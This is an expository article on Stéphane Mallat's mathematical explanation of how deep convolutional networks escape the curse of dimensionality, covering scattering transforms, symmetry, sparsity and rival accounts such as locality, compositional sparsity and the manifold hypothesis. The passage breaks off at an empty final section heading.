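# Stéphane Mallat on deep learning and the curse of dimensionality

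## Why learning in high dimension needs prior knowledge

The curse of dimensionality is that the number of examples a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of variables when it can assume only that the function it is learning is locally smooth. Stéphane Mallat, a French mathematician known for his work on wavelets (short oscillations used, among other things, to compress images), starts his account of deep learning there. He argues that learning from examples in high dimension is impossible unless the problem has strong regularities that the learner can exploit, and that deep networks work because they exploit some such regularities.

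Mallat has held the data science chair at the Collège de France in Paris since 2017 and won the top medal of CNRS, the French national research organisation, in 2025, according to its *Between mathematics and computer science* (2025). He made the argument in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016), then in his inaugural lecture of 11 January 2018 and the course that followed, whose title translates as "Learning and the curse of high dimension". His later courses covered deep networks (2019), multiscale models and convolutional networks (2020), sparse representations (2021), information and complexity (2022), statistical physics (2023), random sampling (2024) and data generation (2025), according to the Collège de France's *Notes des Cours de Stéphane Mallat*.

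### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, each piece of data x is a list of d numbers and comes with an answer y. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, d is a million, and y might be the name of the animal in the image. If every x has a single right answer, then y = f(x) for some unknown function f. The learner uses n examples, which are pairs of x and y, to approximate f.

The aim of learning is generalization, which means accuracy on new data. Accuracy on the training examples alone is easy, since a lookup table achieves it. In *Sciences des données*, his summary of the 2018 course, Mallat limits the new data to data "of the same type" as the examples. In a short talk introducing the course, he compared learning to the work of a chemist who runs a few experiments and draws a regular curve through the results to predict those of other experiments. The curve is a good guess only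 because the underlying phenomenon is regular.

Mallat's 2016 paper tries to explain convolutional networks. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the image, computing a weighted sum of nearby values at every position. It then applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the filter weights to reduce errors on the examples. The standard example in Mallat's slides *Deep Neural Network Mathematical Mysteries for High Dimensional Learning* is a 2012 network that was trained on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories and reached a test error of 15.3%. Later networks reduced this to about 5%.

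Mallat calls this kind of task prediction and distinguishes it from modelling, where the data come without answers and the learner estimates their probability density p(x). A good model can generate new data. Diffusion models are a current method for doing this. A network learns to remove noise, and applying it repeatedly turns pure noise into a new image or sound. Mallat devoted his 2025 course, *AI Data Generation Through Transport and Denoising*, to this method. Both f and p are functions of d variables, so high dimension is an obstacle to both prediction and modelling. The derivation below is for prediction.

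### How many examples local smoothness requires

The weakest useful assumption about f is that it is Lipschitz, which means that its value changes by at most a constant C times the distance between inputs, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖. A natural method is then to predict, for each new x, the value of f at the nearest example. The error is at most C times the distance to that example.

Zarka and Mallat (2018) prove in the course notes, *L'apprentissage face à la malédiction de la grande dimension*, that this bound is tight. Let a be the example nearest to the most isolated point of the space, and let ε be the distance between them. Suppose the true function is the cone f(x) = C‖x − a‖, which is Lipschitz. The method predicts 0 at the isolated point, but the true value is Cε, so the error is exactly Cε.

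Guaranteeing a small error therefore requires examples that cover the space, so that every point lies within ε of at least one of them. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, and take C = 1. Covering the cube then takes about ε^(−d) examples. With one example in each cell of side 0.1, a square needs 100 examples, a 10-dimensional cube needs ten billion, and the cube for a million-pixel image needs a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros.

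Even this count is too low in very high dimension, because the cells become large. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corner is 0.05 times the square root of d, which is 0.07 in the square and 50 for the million-pixel image. Zarka and Mallat's lower bound on the number of balls of radius ε needed is ε^(−d) multiplied by (d/2πe)^(d/2), and the second factor also grows rapidly once d passes about 17. With ε = 0.1 and a million pixels, the bound has more than three million digits.

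Halving the error multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^d, or 1,024 in dimension 10. Mallat writes in the course summary that beyond ten dimensions there are typically never enough examples to reach a small error, and the notes with Zarka already describe the number as gigantic at dimension 5 or 6. Real datasets are far smaller. Mallat observes that in most applications the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to d, and the 1.2 million photographs are consistent with this. Nearly every new image is therefore far from every example and has no close neighbours to interpolate from.

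### Why a better algorithm does not help

Nearest-neighbour prediction is crude, but a more sophisticated method cannot need less data if it assumes only local smoothness. Suppose a ball of radius r contains no example, and consider a bump that has height r at the centre of the ball, slopes down to zero at its edge and is zero everywhere else. The bump is Lipschitz, and so is the same bump turned upside down. Both functions equal zero on every example, so any algorithm must give the same prediction for both. At the centre they differ by 2r, so the prediction there is wrong by at least r for one of them.

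Bronstein, Bruna, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, extend this to a family of functions. They cut every axis in two, which divides the space into 2^d regions, and put one bump in each, pointing up or down at random. Seeing the bump in one region gives no information about the direction of the others. The learner's error therefore stays constant until it has observed most of the regions. For a million-pixel image, the number of regions has more than 300,000 digits.

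Neural networks are also subject to the curse of dimensionality. A theorem from around 1990 established that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes, given enough neurons. Mallat writes in his slides, "No big deal: curse of dimensionality still there", because the number of neurons needed for a Lipschitz function again grows like ε^(−d). *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) states more generally that the curse does not depend on the method of approximation.

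Learning is no easier if the error only has to be small on average, rather than everywhere. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates a theorem that the statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982. Given m random examples with some noise in the answers, the best mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee shrinks only like m^(−2s/(2s+d)), where s measures the smoothness of the function. For a Lipschitz function, s is 1, so a mean squared error of 0.01 requires, up to a constant, 10^(d+2) examples, or a trillion in dimension 10.

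Assuming that f is smoother reduces the number of examples needed, but far too little. If f is close to a polynomial around each point, with an error that shrinks like the distance to the power α, the number falls from ε^(−d) to about ε^(−d/α). Zarka and Mallat note that α is rarely larger than 2 or 3. With α = 2 and an error of ε = 0.1, the million-pixel image still needs about 10^(500,000) examples.

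These are worst-case results. They prove that any learner that assumes only local smoothness will fail on some locally smooth function unless it has exponentially many examples. They do not prove that recognising animals is such a function, and the performance of networks trained on about a million photographs is good evidence that it is not. Something about the problem must be more regular than the Lipschitz condition requires, but the theorems do not show what. One possibility is that f satisfies a stronger condition. Another is the manifold hypothesis, under which the data lie near a surface of far lower dimension and the examples need to cover only that surface.

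### Priors, and where they come from

A prior is anything the learner or its designer assumes about the problem before seeing the data. Mathematically, it is a restricted class of candidate functions, from which the algorithm picks the one that best fits the examples. In *Notes and Comments on S. Mallat's Lectures at Collège de France (2020)*, an informal record by a listener, Campagne (2020) reports that Mallat said one cannot learn without prior information, and that the stronger it is, the less data one needs.

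Knowing that f is linear can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. If f is a weighted sum of the million pixel values plus a constant, a million and one well-chosen examples determine it everywhere. Each example constrains f far away as well as nearby. Under the Lipschitz condition, an example constrains f tightly only in its own neighbourhood, which is why Mallat's course summary calls for a "global" regularity much stronger than Lipschitz.

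Few interesting problems are linear, and a class that is too small will not contain a good approximation of f. Statisticians call the resulting error bias. A class that is too large leads to variance, because some of its many functions fit the examples by luck and do badly on new data. Zarka and Mallat bound the total error by the error of the best function in the class plus twice the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between the true average error and the average error on the examples.

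For a finite class H and errors between 0 and 1, that gap is at most the square root of (log|H| + log(2/δ))/(2n), with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and a thousand examples, it stays below about 0.1 with 99% probability. The class used by nearest-neighbour prediction is too rich for the bound to help. It has one free value per example, so log|H| grows as fast as n and the bound never shrinks. Deep networks look even worse by this count because they have many more parameters than examples, which Campagne (2018) calls a paradox in *Notes et commentaires au sujet des conférences de S. Mallat*. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, so a network can still generalize well when the bound is large.

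In his inaugural lecture, Mallat distinguished regularities the designer knows in advance from those the algorithm discovers. Kernel methods are his example of using the first kind. The designer chooses a measure of similarity between inputs, which amounts to fixing a list of features of x, and the algorithm learns only how to weight those features in a sum. The method works if f is nearly linear in the chosen features. A neural network also learns the features, so it can find regularities that nobody specified.

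Campagne's notes of the 2018 course state that even neural networks need prior information, and that their architecture supplies it. (Other writers call this kind of prior an inductive bias.) For instance, a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which Mallat reads as an assumption that small shifts of the image leave the answer unchanged. The network learns within a class of functions that its designer has already narrowed.

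It is much less clear what the network discovers there. In his 2016 paper, Mallat called the nature of the regularity one of the core mathematical problems, and according to the 2018 notes, mathematicians do not yet have a good definition of regularity in high dimension. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Mathematical mysteries of deep neural networks*, he wrote that "we mostly do not understand" the mathematics by which networks avoid the curse. His own proposals are scale separation, symmetry and sparsity.

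## Mallat's explanation: scales, symmetry and sparsity

### Shrinking the data without merging the classes

When there are too few examples to fill the space of images, a learner can try to make the space smaller. In his 2016 paper, Mallat does this by replacing each input x with a new description Φ(x). Φ must contract the space by reducing the differences between inputs, especially inputs with the same answer. It must also separate inputs from different classes by at least some distance ε, so ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≥ ε whenever f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f(x) is the correct answer for x. Mapping every image to the same point would contract the space completely but make the classes impossible to tell apart, so the right balance depends on f.

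Discarding some weighted sums of the pixels rarely works, because the function f would have to be constant along every discarded direction, and straight lines in the space of images do not usually preserve the class. For example, the midpoint between a photograph of a dog and the same photograph shifted by 50 pixels is a double exposure. Mallat therefore wants Φ to make the sets of inputs that share an answer nearly flat, which he calls linearization. A linear classifier can then ignore the variation along each set. In his account, a deep network does this gradually, contracting and flattening a little more at each layer.

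### Local symmetries

Flattening these sets requires knowing in which directions f stays constant. These directions are hard to find by comparing each example with its neighbours, because in high dimension an example has almost no close neighbours. Mallat instead looks for transformations that preserve the value of f for all inputs.

A transformation g is a symmetry of f if f(g.x) = f(x) for every x, where g.x is the transformed input. It is a local symmetry if this holds only while g is small, and how small g must be may depend on x. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, give the example of a handwritten 1, which is still a 1 after slight bending but becomes a 7 under a larger deformation.

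Translations are the most familiar symmetry of images, but invariance to them removes only two dimensions out of a million, because two numbers, a horizontal and a vertical shift, specify any translation. A deformation gives every point u its own displacement τ(u) and turns the image x(u) into x(u − τ(u)). The displacements must vary smoothly, but no fixed, finite list of numbers describes all of them. A function that is invariant to small deformations is therefore constant in far more directions than one that is invariant only to translations. Much of Mallat's argument depends on this step, but he does not calculate how much it reduces the number of examples needed, and he lists the missing approximation theorems among the open problems.

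### Why averaging and the Fourier transform fail

The easiest way to make a description insensitive to small shifts is to average the image over windows of width 2^J. Averaging is also stable under deformation, but it erases all detail much finer than the window. If the window covers the whole image, only the mean brightness remains.

The Fourier transform keeps the fine detail. It writes a signal as a sum of pure waves, and a shift changes only the phases of the waves, so their strengths are invariant to translation. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) explains that deformation, however, can change these strengths a lot. Stretching a sound by 1% lowers all its frequencies by about 1%, so a tone at 10 hertz moves to about 9.9, but a tone at 1,000 hertz moves to about 990. If the higher tone lasts for several seconds, its peak is less than one hertz wide, so the old and new peaks do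 not overlap, and the wave strengths differ as much as those of two unrelated tones. Because the shift grows in proportion to the frequency, the change in the wave strengths cannot be bounded by a fixed constant times the size of the stretch.

A wavelet responds to a band of frequencies whose width is proportional to its central frequency. At 1,000 hertz, a band one octave wide runs from roughly 700 to 1,400 hertz, so shifting a tone by 10 hertz barely changes the response. Mallat recommends at least twelve wavelets per octave for audio, which still leaves bands about 60 hertz wide at that frequency. However, a single wavelet cannot distinguish two nearby tones within its band.

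### Building the scattering transform

The scattering transform combines wavelets with averaging. It first convolves the image with copies of one wavelet ψ, rotated to K orientations and stretched to a series of scales, each double the last. The resulting coefficients are equivariant to translation, meaning that they shift when the image shifts. Averaging them directly would give zero, because a wavelet has an average of zero. Any other linear operation that is invariant to translation would also give zero, so the next step has to be non-linear.

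Bruna and Mallat require the non-linearity to commute with deformations, so it must act on each coefficient separately. If it must also preserve the size of the signal and never increase distances, it can only be the modulus |x ⋆ ψ|, up to a constant phase (⋆ denotes convolution). The wavelets are complex-valued, so the modulus measures the strength of the oscillation near each point and discards its phase. Averaging the modulus over the window gives the first-order coefficients, which resemble the features that dominated image and audio recognition until about 2010. Engineers computed those features over small windows, such as 16 by 16 pixels or 50 milliseconds, because larger windows lost too much information.

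A second layer recovers part of what the averaging loses. Suppose a sound contains tones at 1,000 and 1,010 hertz. Both fall in the same wavelet band, and their interference makes the modulus rise and fall ten times a second. Averaging over a long window removes this beat, but a second wavelet transform, applied to the modulus before the averaging, detects it. The second-order coefficients have the form ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ, where φ is the averaging window. In an image, they measure how narrow stripes and other fine details vary over larger distances. Mallat calls these coefficients scale interactions.

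The process could continue, but two layers are usually enough because little is left to measure after them. On photographs from the Caltech-101 dataset, with a window scale of 128 pixels, Bruna and Mallat found 73% of the signal's energy in the first-order coefficients, 22% in the second-order and 3.6% in the third-order.

The description is also small. For an image of N by N pixels and a window covering all of it, there are about (K log₂ N)²/2 coefficients. With N = 256 and K = 8, log₂ N is 8 and the formula gives 64²/2 = 2,048 coefficients for 65,536 pixels. Bruna and Mallat's exact formula gives 1,857: one overall average, 64 first-order coefficients and 1,792 second-order ones (28 pairs of different scales times 64 pairs of orientations).

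### The stability bound

Mallat's main theorem about the transform is that a small deformation of the image causes only a small change in its coefficients. Write S_J x for the coefficients of x and x_τ for the image after the deformation. Then, leaving out a term that is small when τ is smooth,

‖S_J x_τ − S_J x‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (2^(−J) ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞).

Here m is the number of wavelet layers, C is a constant that does not depend on the image or the deformation, ‖τ‖∞ is the largest displacement and ‖∇τ‖∞ is the largest local stretch. If the image and the window are both 256 pixels wide, a ten-pixel shift adds 10/256, or about 0.04, to the bracket. A 1% horizontal stretch about the image's centre adds 0.01 for the stretch and 0.005 for the displacement at the edges.

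The full theorem in Mallat's 2011 paper has an additional logarithmic factor, which disappears for signals of limited extent when the window is large enough. The proof uses the fact that deforming the image has nearly the same effect as deforming the wavelets, which changes them little because they are smooth and short. For a uniform stretch, Mallat also proves a lower bound of the same order, so the estimate can be improved by at most a constant factor in that case.

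A description that gave every image the same coefficients would satisfy the stability bound but be useless. Mallat also proves that, for suitable wavelets, the full set of coefficients has the same total energy as the image. A nonzero image therefore cannot have all-zero coefficients, but two different images could still have nearly the same ones.

The evidence that the transform separates images is therefore experimental. In the 2016 paper, Mallat started from random noise and adjusted it until its first- and second-order coefficients matched those of a target image. For textures and a turbulent fluid, this restored shapes, such as filaments, that a Gaussian model with N² covariances missed. The method failed for a photograph of a motorcycle because the patterns needed for recognition disappeared.

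### Locality and the comparison with physics

The scheme is local because its filters are small, typically less than ten pixels wide in a convolutional network. If each layer also halves the sampling density, the region a filter covers in the original image doubles with each layer. The network can then build large structures from local combinations of smaller ones, and no layer has to process all pairs of distant pixels. A 256 by 256 image has about two billion such pairs, compared with the 28 pairs of scales in the scattering transform.

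Mallat compares this with how physicists handle many interacting particles. The pull of a distant galaxy on a star hardly depends on where each star in the galaxy lies, so a few numbers can represent the whole group. Multipole methods use larger groups at greater distances, which greatly reduces the number of interactions to compute. He adds that separating scales is not enough for more complex systems, such as quantum ones, where small and large structures affect each other. He thinks learning has the same difficulty, which the second-order coefficients partly address.

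He also sees a similarity with how statistical physics treats symmetries, and cites a 2011 article by Glinsky on renormalization and the scattering transform. Renormalization describes a system at successively coarser scales, averaging out fine detail while keeping track of its effect on what remains. In the 2016 paper, he offers this only as an analogy. More direct support comes from chemistry, where a version of the transform that is also invariant to rotation gave good estimates of molecules' quantum energies.

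### Sparsity

Wavelet coefficients of natural images are mostly close to zero, with a few large values at edges and other abrupt changes. This sparsity limits how much the modulus reduces the distance between signals. The modulus makes the coefficients 3 and −3 equal, but it leaves 3 and 0 as far apart as before. It brings two coefficients closer only when both are non-zero, so signals with few non-zero coefficients remain easier to tell apart.

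Sparsity can also help reduce variation within a class. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) study soft-thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. They model each class as a set of centres surrounded by Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of d dimensions, so the total noise is σ²d. If the centres are sparse, with the r-th largest coefficient shrinking like r^(−s) for some s above 1/2, thresholding reduces the noise to the order of σ^(2−1/s) log d. The noise then grows logarithmically with d rather than linearly, and the class means hardly move.

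In this analysis, thresholds make each class more compact, and rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero, move the classes apart. Suppose two classes have Gaussian coefficients with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2. No linear classifier can use this difference in spread. After the rectifier, the means are about 0.4 and 0.8, so a linear classifier can start to separate the classes.

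### Learned filters and larger symmetry groups

Scattering handles translations and small deformations, but members of a class also differ in other ways. In the second half of the 2016 paper, Mallat extends the scheme to networks with learned filters. The main change is that a layer can combine channels, where a channel is the output of one filter at all positions.

Rotation shows why this helps. If the filters have eight orientations spaced 22.5 degrees apart, rotating an image by 22.5 degrees rotates the position of each response and moves it to the next orientation channel. This shifts the responses along the list of channels, so the next layer can filter along that list just as it filters across the image. Similarly, raising a note's pitch without changing its duration multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor, which shifts them along a logarithmic frequency axis.

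Mallat proposes that deeper layers repeat this with more complicated transformations. The symmetries at layer j form a group G_j that combines the previous group G_(j−1) with a new family H_j, written G_j = G_(j−1) ⋊ H_j. The sequence begins with translations. Early additions might be rotations, changes of size or coloured lighting, and later ones might turn one style of chair into another. He proves that if the groups grow this way, every layer must perform a generalised convolution over the previous group. Contraction along these symmetries could push similar-looking members of different classes together, so the network also needs separate families of channels to keep them apart. Learned filters provide these by responding sparsely to specific patterns.

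Training adjusts filter weights to reduce errors without explicitly searching for such groups, which Mallat describes as a "mathematical ghost behind filters". He also notes that general networks need not satisfy the nesting condition beyond translations. The theorem about scattering is therefore much firmer than the account of deep layers. Mallat calls that account "only a framework" and writes that a full understanding would still need, among other things, measures of complexity and a guarantee that filter training converges.

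### How far fixed filters go

If deformations account for most of the variation in a dataset, fixed wavelets should do well, particularly when examples are scarce. Bruna and Mallat tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 300 training examples, their best scattering classifier had an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 7.2% for a convolutional network that learned all its filters. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 1.03% and 1.52%. The learned network was slightly ahead at 10,000, but with all 60,000 examples, scattering with a more flexible classifier had an error rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.53% for the network. These comparisons exclude networks trained on additional, artificially deformed digits.

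When they ran the same flexible classifier on the strengths of a Fourier transform computed in small windows, the error was 0.8%, nearly twice that of scattering, as expected from the stability argument. On CUReT, a set of photographs of 61 materials under varying light and angle, the error was 1% with Fourier strengths, 0.5% with first-order scattering and 0.2% with both orders.

Photographs of objects are harder to classify than handwritten digits. Zarka and colleagues report that a linear classifier using fixed scattering coefficients had an error of 0.8% on MNIST but 27.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Scattering helped considerably on CIFAR-10, where classifying directly from the pixels gave an error of 60.5%, but a network with a single learned hidden layer did slightly better, at 26.5%. Fixed scattering networks also fell short of the best results on ImageNet,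 a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

Zarka and colleagues then kept the wavelets fixed and learned only how to combine the channels at each position, followed by soft-thresholding. Their network had fewer layers than ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from 2016, but matched its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is strong evidence that a network can reach that accuracy without learning its spatial filters. It also shows that the missing knowledge is in how the channels are combined, which is where Mallat's theory can prove the least.

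### Generating data from scattering statistics

Mallat's current work applies the same priors to modelling. *MGD* (Lempereur, Cuvelle–Magar and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes a way to generate new data without training a neural network. The method first measures scattering moments, which are averages that record the strength and sparsity of the wavelet coefficients and the correlations between scales. It then samples from the maximum entropy distribution, the most random distribution with those averages.

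Standard samplers for such distributions can take exponentially long to move between separate clusters of likely outcomes. Moment guided diffusion starts from noise, as a diffusion model does, and moves a population of samples towards the data in a fixed time. At each step it steers the population's averages along a path from their values for noise to their values for the data. Noise added throughout the process spreads the samples as widely as possible given those averages. In a one-dimensional test with two clusters, the number of steps stayed nearly constant as the barrier between the clusters grew, but a poorly chosen list of averages required about a hundred times as many steps.

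The method used 2,392 moments to produce 128 by 128 images of turbulence and of the distribution of dark matter that look like the originals. It also reproduced the stock market's bursts of activity, using 217 moments measured from a single series of 6,060 daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The distribution of volatility over five-day periods matched too, although the method did not impose it. Lempereur and colleagues prove convergence to the maximum entropy distribution only in special cases, such as when the moments are covariances. They conjecture that in general the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the variance of the added noise, and their numerical tests are consistent with this.

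They also tried the method on centred photographs of faces. The samples had realistic edges and smooth areas but no recognisable faces. Scattering moments are averages over the whole image, so the model treats every position alike, but a face has its eyes, nose and mouth in particular places.

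## Rival explanations and the evidence between them

Researchers on all sides accept that learning in high dimension needs some special structure, because theorems show that local smoothness is not enough. They disagree about which structure matters most and whether the designer has to build it into the network. Mallat's answer combines locality, separate scales, symmetry and sparsity. Others attribute successful learning mainly to locality, to composition from parts, or to real data having few dimensions.

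### Locality or symmetry

Convolutional networks build in locality by using small filters, and translation symmetry by using the same filters at every position (weight sharing). Locally connected networks also use small filters but learn separate ones for each position, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the symmetry.

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, made this comparison for kernel methods. Their target was a sum of random functions, each depending on one patch of adjacent variables. The learner also worked on patches, each containing w variables and at least as large as the target's. Its mean squared error shrank like n^(−α/w), where n is the number of examples and α measures the smoothness of the patch functions. The total number of variables, d, does not affect this rate. With w =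 3 and α = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples. A learner that treats all the variables together has w = d, so with nine variables, halving its error takes 512 times as many examples.

Weight sharing did not change the rate. It only divided the number of examples needed by the number of patch positions, because a learner without it must relearn the same function at each position. Favero and colleagues derived the rate with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and their numerical experiments agreed with it. On CIFAR-10, smaller patches also made the error fall faster.

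Xiao and Pennington (2022), in *Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning*, found that symmetry has a large effect on how accurately networks classify real images. They trained networks with eight hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and computed the predictions of infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods. At infinite width, a locally connected network and a convolutional one make identical predictions, and they classified 67% of test images correctly. Averaging the last layer over all positions, which makes a convolutional network insensitive to shifts, raised its accuracy to 77%. Convolutional networks of ordinary width reached 78% without the averaging and 84% with it.

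These results are compatible, because a constant factor in the number of examples can matter greatly when the dataset has a fixed size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 1,024 patch positions. The formula of Favero and colleagues implies that a local learner without weight sharing would need 1,024 times as many images to reach the same error as a local learner with weight sharing. With the same number of images, its error would be about twice as large, assuming patches of nine grey pixels and α = 1.

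Both studies vary only translation symmetry, which Mallat considers weak. The targets in the kernel study are not invariant to deformation, so the study cannot show whether locality matters more than deformation invariance, the symmetry he relies on most. The targets also have no interactions between distant patches, and when such interactions exist, weight sharing may affect the rate as well. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial languages with tree-like grammars. Convolutional networks improved faster with more data than transformers, the language-model architecture in which every position can draw on every other. According to their theory, translation symmetry gives the convolutional networks access to stronger correlations between words.

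An experiment could settle the question using images whose classes are invariant to deformations up to a size the experimenter controls. Researchers would train networks with and without local filters, and with and without built-in stability to deformation, on a wide range of dataset sizes. The property that overcomes the curse of dimensionality is the one that changes the rate at which error falls as the dataset grows, not only the constant factor.

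### Composition from parts

Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his colleagues think the essential structure is composition. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it combines simpler functions, each with a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of these functions grows at most polynomially with d. For example, one can find the largest of eight numbers by comparing them in pairs, then the four winners in pairs, then the last two, so that each comparison has only two inputs.

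Poggio's group proved in 2017 that a deep network whose connections follow these steps can approximate such a function to within ε using about dε^(−2) parameters. A network with one hidden layer may need ε^(−d). With ten variables and an error of 0.1, the deep network needs about 1,000 parameters, while the shallow one may need ten billion. Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a circuit of simple logic gates can compute it. This is a reason to expect compositional sparsity in practical problems.

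The class is so broad, however, that probably no efficient algorithm can learn every function in it. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to invert. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 that if such functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit computes. Compositional sparsity therefore explains how a network can represent a function, but not how it finds the right one from examples. Danhofer and colleagues accept this and suggest that learning also needs a suitable architecture, such as one with local filters, or data that include intermediate steps, such as written reasoning.

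*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives as a counterexample the path of a mass under the gravity of several others, which depends on all of them and not on a few functions with few inputs. But the total force is a sum of pairwise pulls, so a computer can calculate the path in small steps that each have few inputs. The example therefore seems to fit the definition, which again shows how little the definition excludes.

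Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied how many examples training requires. Their random hierarchy model generates artificial data, starting from the class label. It replaces the label with one of m strings of b features, then replaces each feature with one of m strings of b lower-level features, and so on. After L levels, this gives an input of d = b^L features. The replacement rules are random, except that two different features can never produce the same string. Strings that come from the same feature are synonyms, so swapping them leaves the class unchanged.

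Deep networks learned this task from about n_c m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes. With 8 classes, m = 8, b = 2 and L = 3, that is 4,096 examples out of about 17 million possible inputs. A fourth level raises the number of examples to 32,768 and the number of possible inputs to 280 trillion. Networks with one hidden layer needed examples in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

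The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, but strings with different meanings usually do not. Up to a common factor, these differences in frequency have size m^(−L/2), and the random fluctuations in a sample of n examples have size (n/n_c)^(−1/2). The two are equal when n = n_c m^L. With more data than that, the network can detect which strings are synonyms. It then treats each string of b features as a single feature, which divides the dimension by b at every level.

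When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the differences in frequency, deep convolutional networks stayed close to random guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Composition therefore helps only if small parts of the input carry some statistical information about the answer.

Synonym swaps are symmetries, and the network contracts the space along them layer by layer, much as Mallat proposes, but they are discrete replacements unrelated to smooth deformation. The model does not need locality either. Fully connected deep networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, also learned the task from a polynomial number of examples. They learn equally well if the inputs are in a different fixed order, so they would still succeed if the parts of each feature were far apart.

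How well the model describes real data is less certain. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives a requirement of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples. This is comparable to what modern networks need, but the researchers chose those values because they seemed reasonable, and assuming five levels and ten synonyms would raise the requirement to a million.

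Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested a hierarchical model on real text. Their tree-grams predict the next token (a word or part of one) by merging neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merging the results, and so on. On a collection of simple stories, tree-grams were about as good as the best available estimate for contexts of up to eight tokens. With longer contexts, up to 32 tokens, they fell behind deep transformers. Das and colleagues note that poor optimization could explain the gap. A tree may also be the wrong structure for longer passages. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) acknowledges that language may have context-dependent effects that no tree-like model can describe.

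A stronger test would independently measure the number of levels and synonyms in a real dataset, use them to predict how many examples a network needs before it treats synonyms alike, and only then train the network.

### Whether data are simply low-dimensional

The manifold hypothesis, that data lie near a surface of far lower dimension, offers a simpler explanation. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on this idea, describes the main methods of modern AI as different ways of finding and using low-dimensional structure.

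Recent theorems support the idea for models that generate data. In *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) study flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise to data. They prove that the distance between the generated and true distributions can shrink at nearly the rate n^(−1/k), where n is the number of training samples and k is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Earlier bounds had the full dimension of the data in the exponent, which is 49,152 for a 128 by 128 colour image.

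Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* that a diffusion model can reach the surface on which the data lie even when its network is quite inaccurate. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the data become more probable. The most common version of the method, run in continuous time, still ends on the surface if the relative error of this estimate stays below 50%. The model may produce some kinds of image too often, but each image will be realistic.

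Both theorems assume that the data have low dimension and provide no evidence that they do. Mallat rejects this assumption in his 2016 paper, where he defines the domain of the data as an open subset of the full space, "not a low-dimensional manifold". In his account, deformations make the data vary in very many directions, but the answer depends on only a few of them.

Even if the data are low-dimensional, the dimension may not be low enough to avoid the curse. Cagnetta and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50 for ImageNet. If the error falls as n^(−1/50), where n is the number of training examples, halving it takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many examples. A very smooth target function would reduce that number, but they consider the required smoothness unrealistic. They also point out that kernel methods can exploit low dimension and smoothness, so these properties do not explain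 why deep networks do better. Deep networks also learn their random hierarchy model, whose data have no low-dimensional structure because the model can produce every possible input.

Applying one fixed rotation of the full pixel space to every training and test image scrambles the images but preserves the distances between them, the dimension of the data and the smoothness of the function. An explanation that depends only on these quantities therefore predicts no loss of accuracy. But when Xiao and Pennington tried this on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks lost their advantage over fully connected ones. On ImageNet, they applied one fixed shuffle to all the pixel values, which also preserves distances. They tested several residual networks, a standard family of deep convolutional networks, and all of them stayed below 35% accuracy.

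Supporters of the manifold hypothesis can reply that the data's low dimension makes the problem solvable, and that the architecture determines whether a network can find the surface on which the data lie. This is plausible, but it gives locality an essential role. Danhofer and colleagues similarly observe that the hard part is learning the map from the data to the surface, and suggest that the two explanations may be complementary.

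Images made of independently placed parts could help distinguish between the rival explanations. Each part adds two dimensions, for its horizontal and vertical position, so 25 parts give a 50-dimensional surface. Favero and colleagues expect that the number of parts won't affect how fast a local network's error falls with more examples, but that a fully connected network will suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Researchers could add parts and count the examples each network needs. Generation would need a separate test, because a classifier can ignore variation that a generator has to reproduce.

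### Built-in or learned priors

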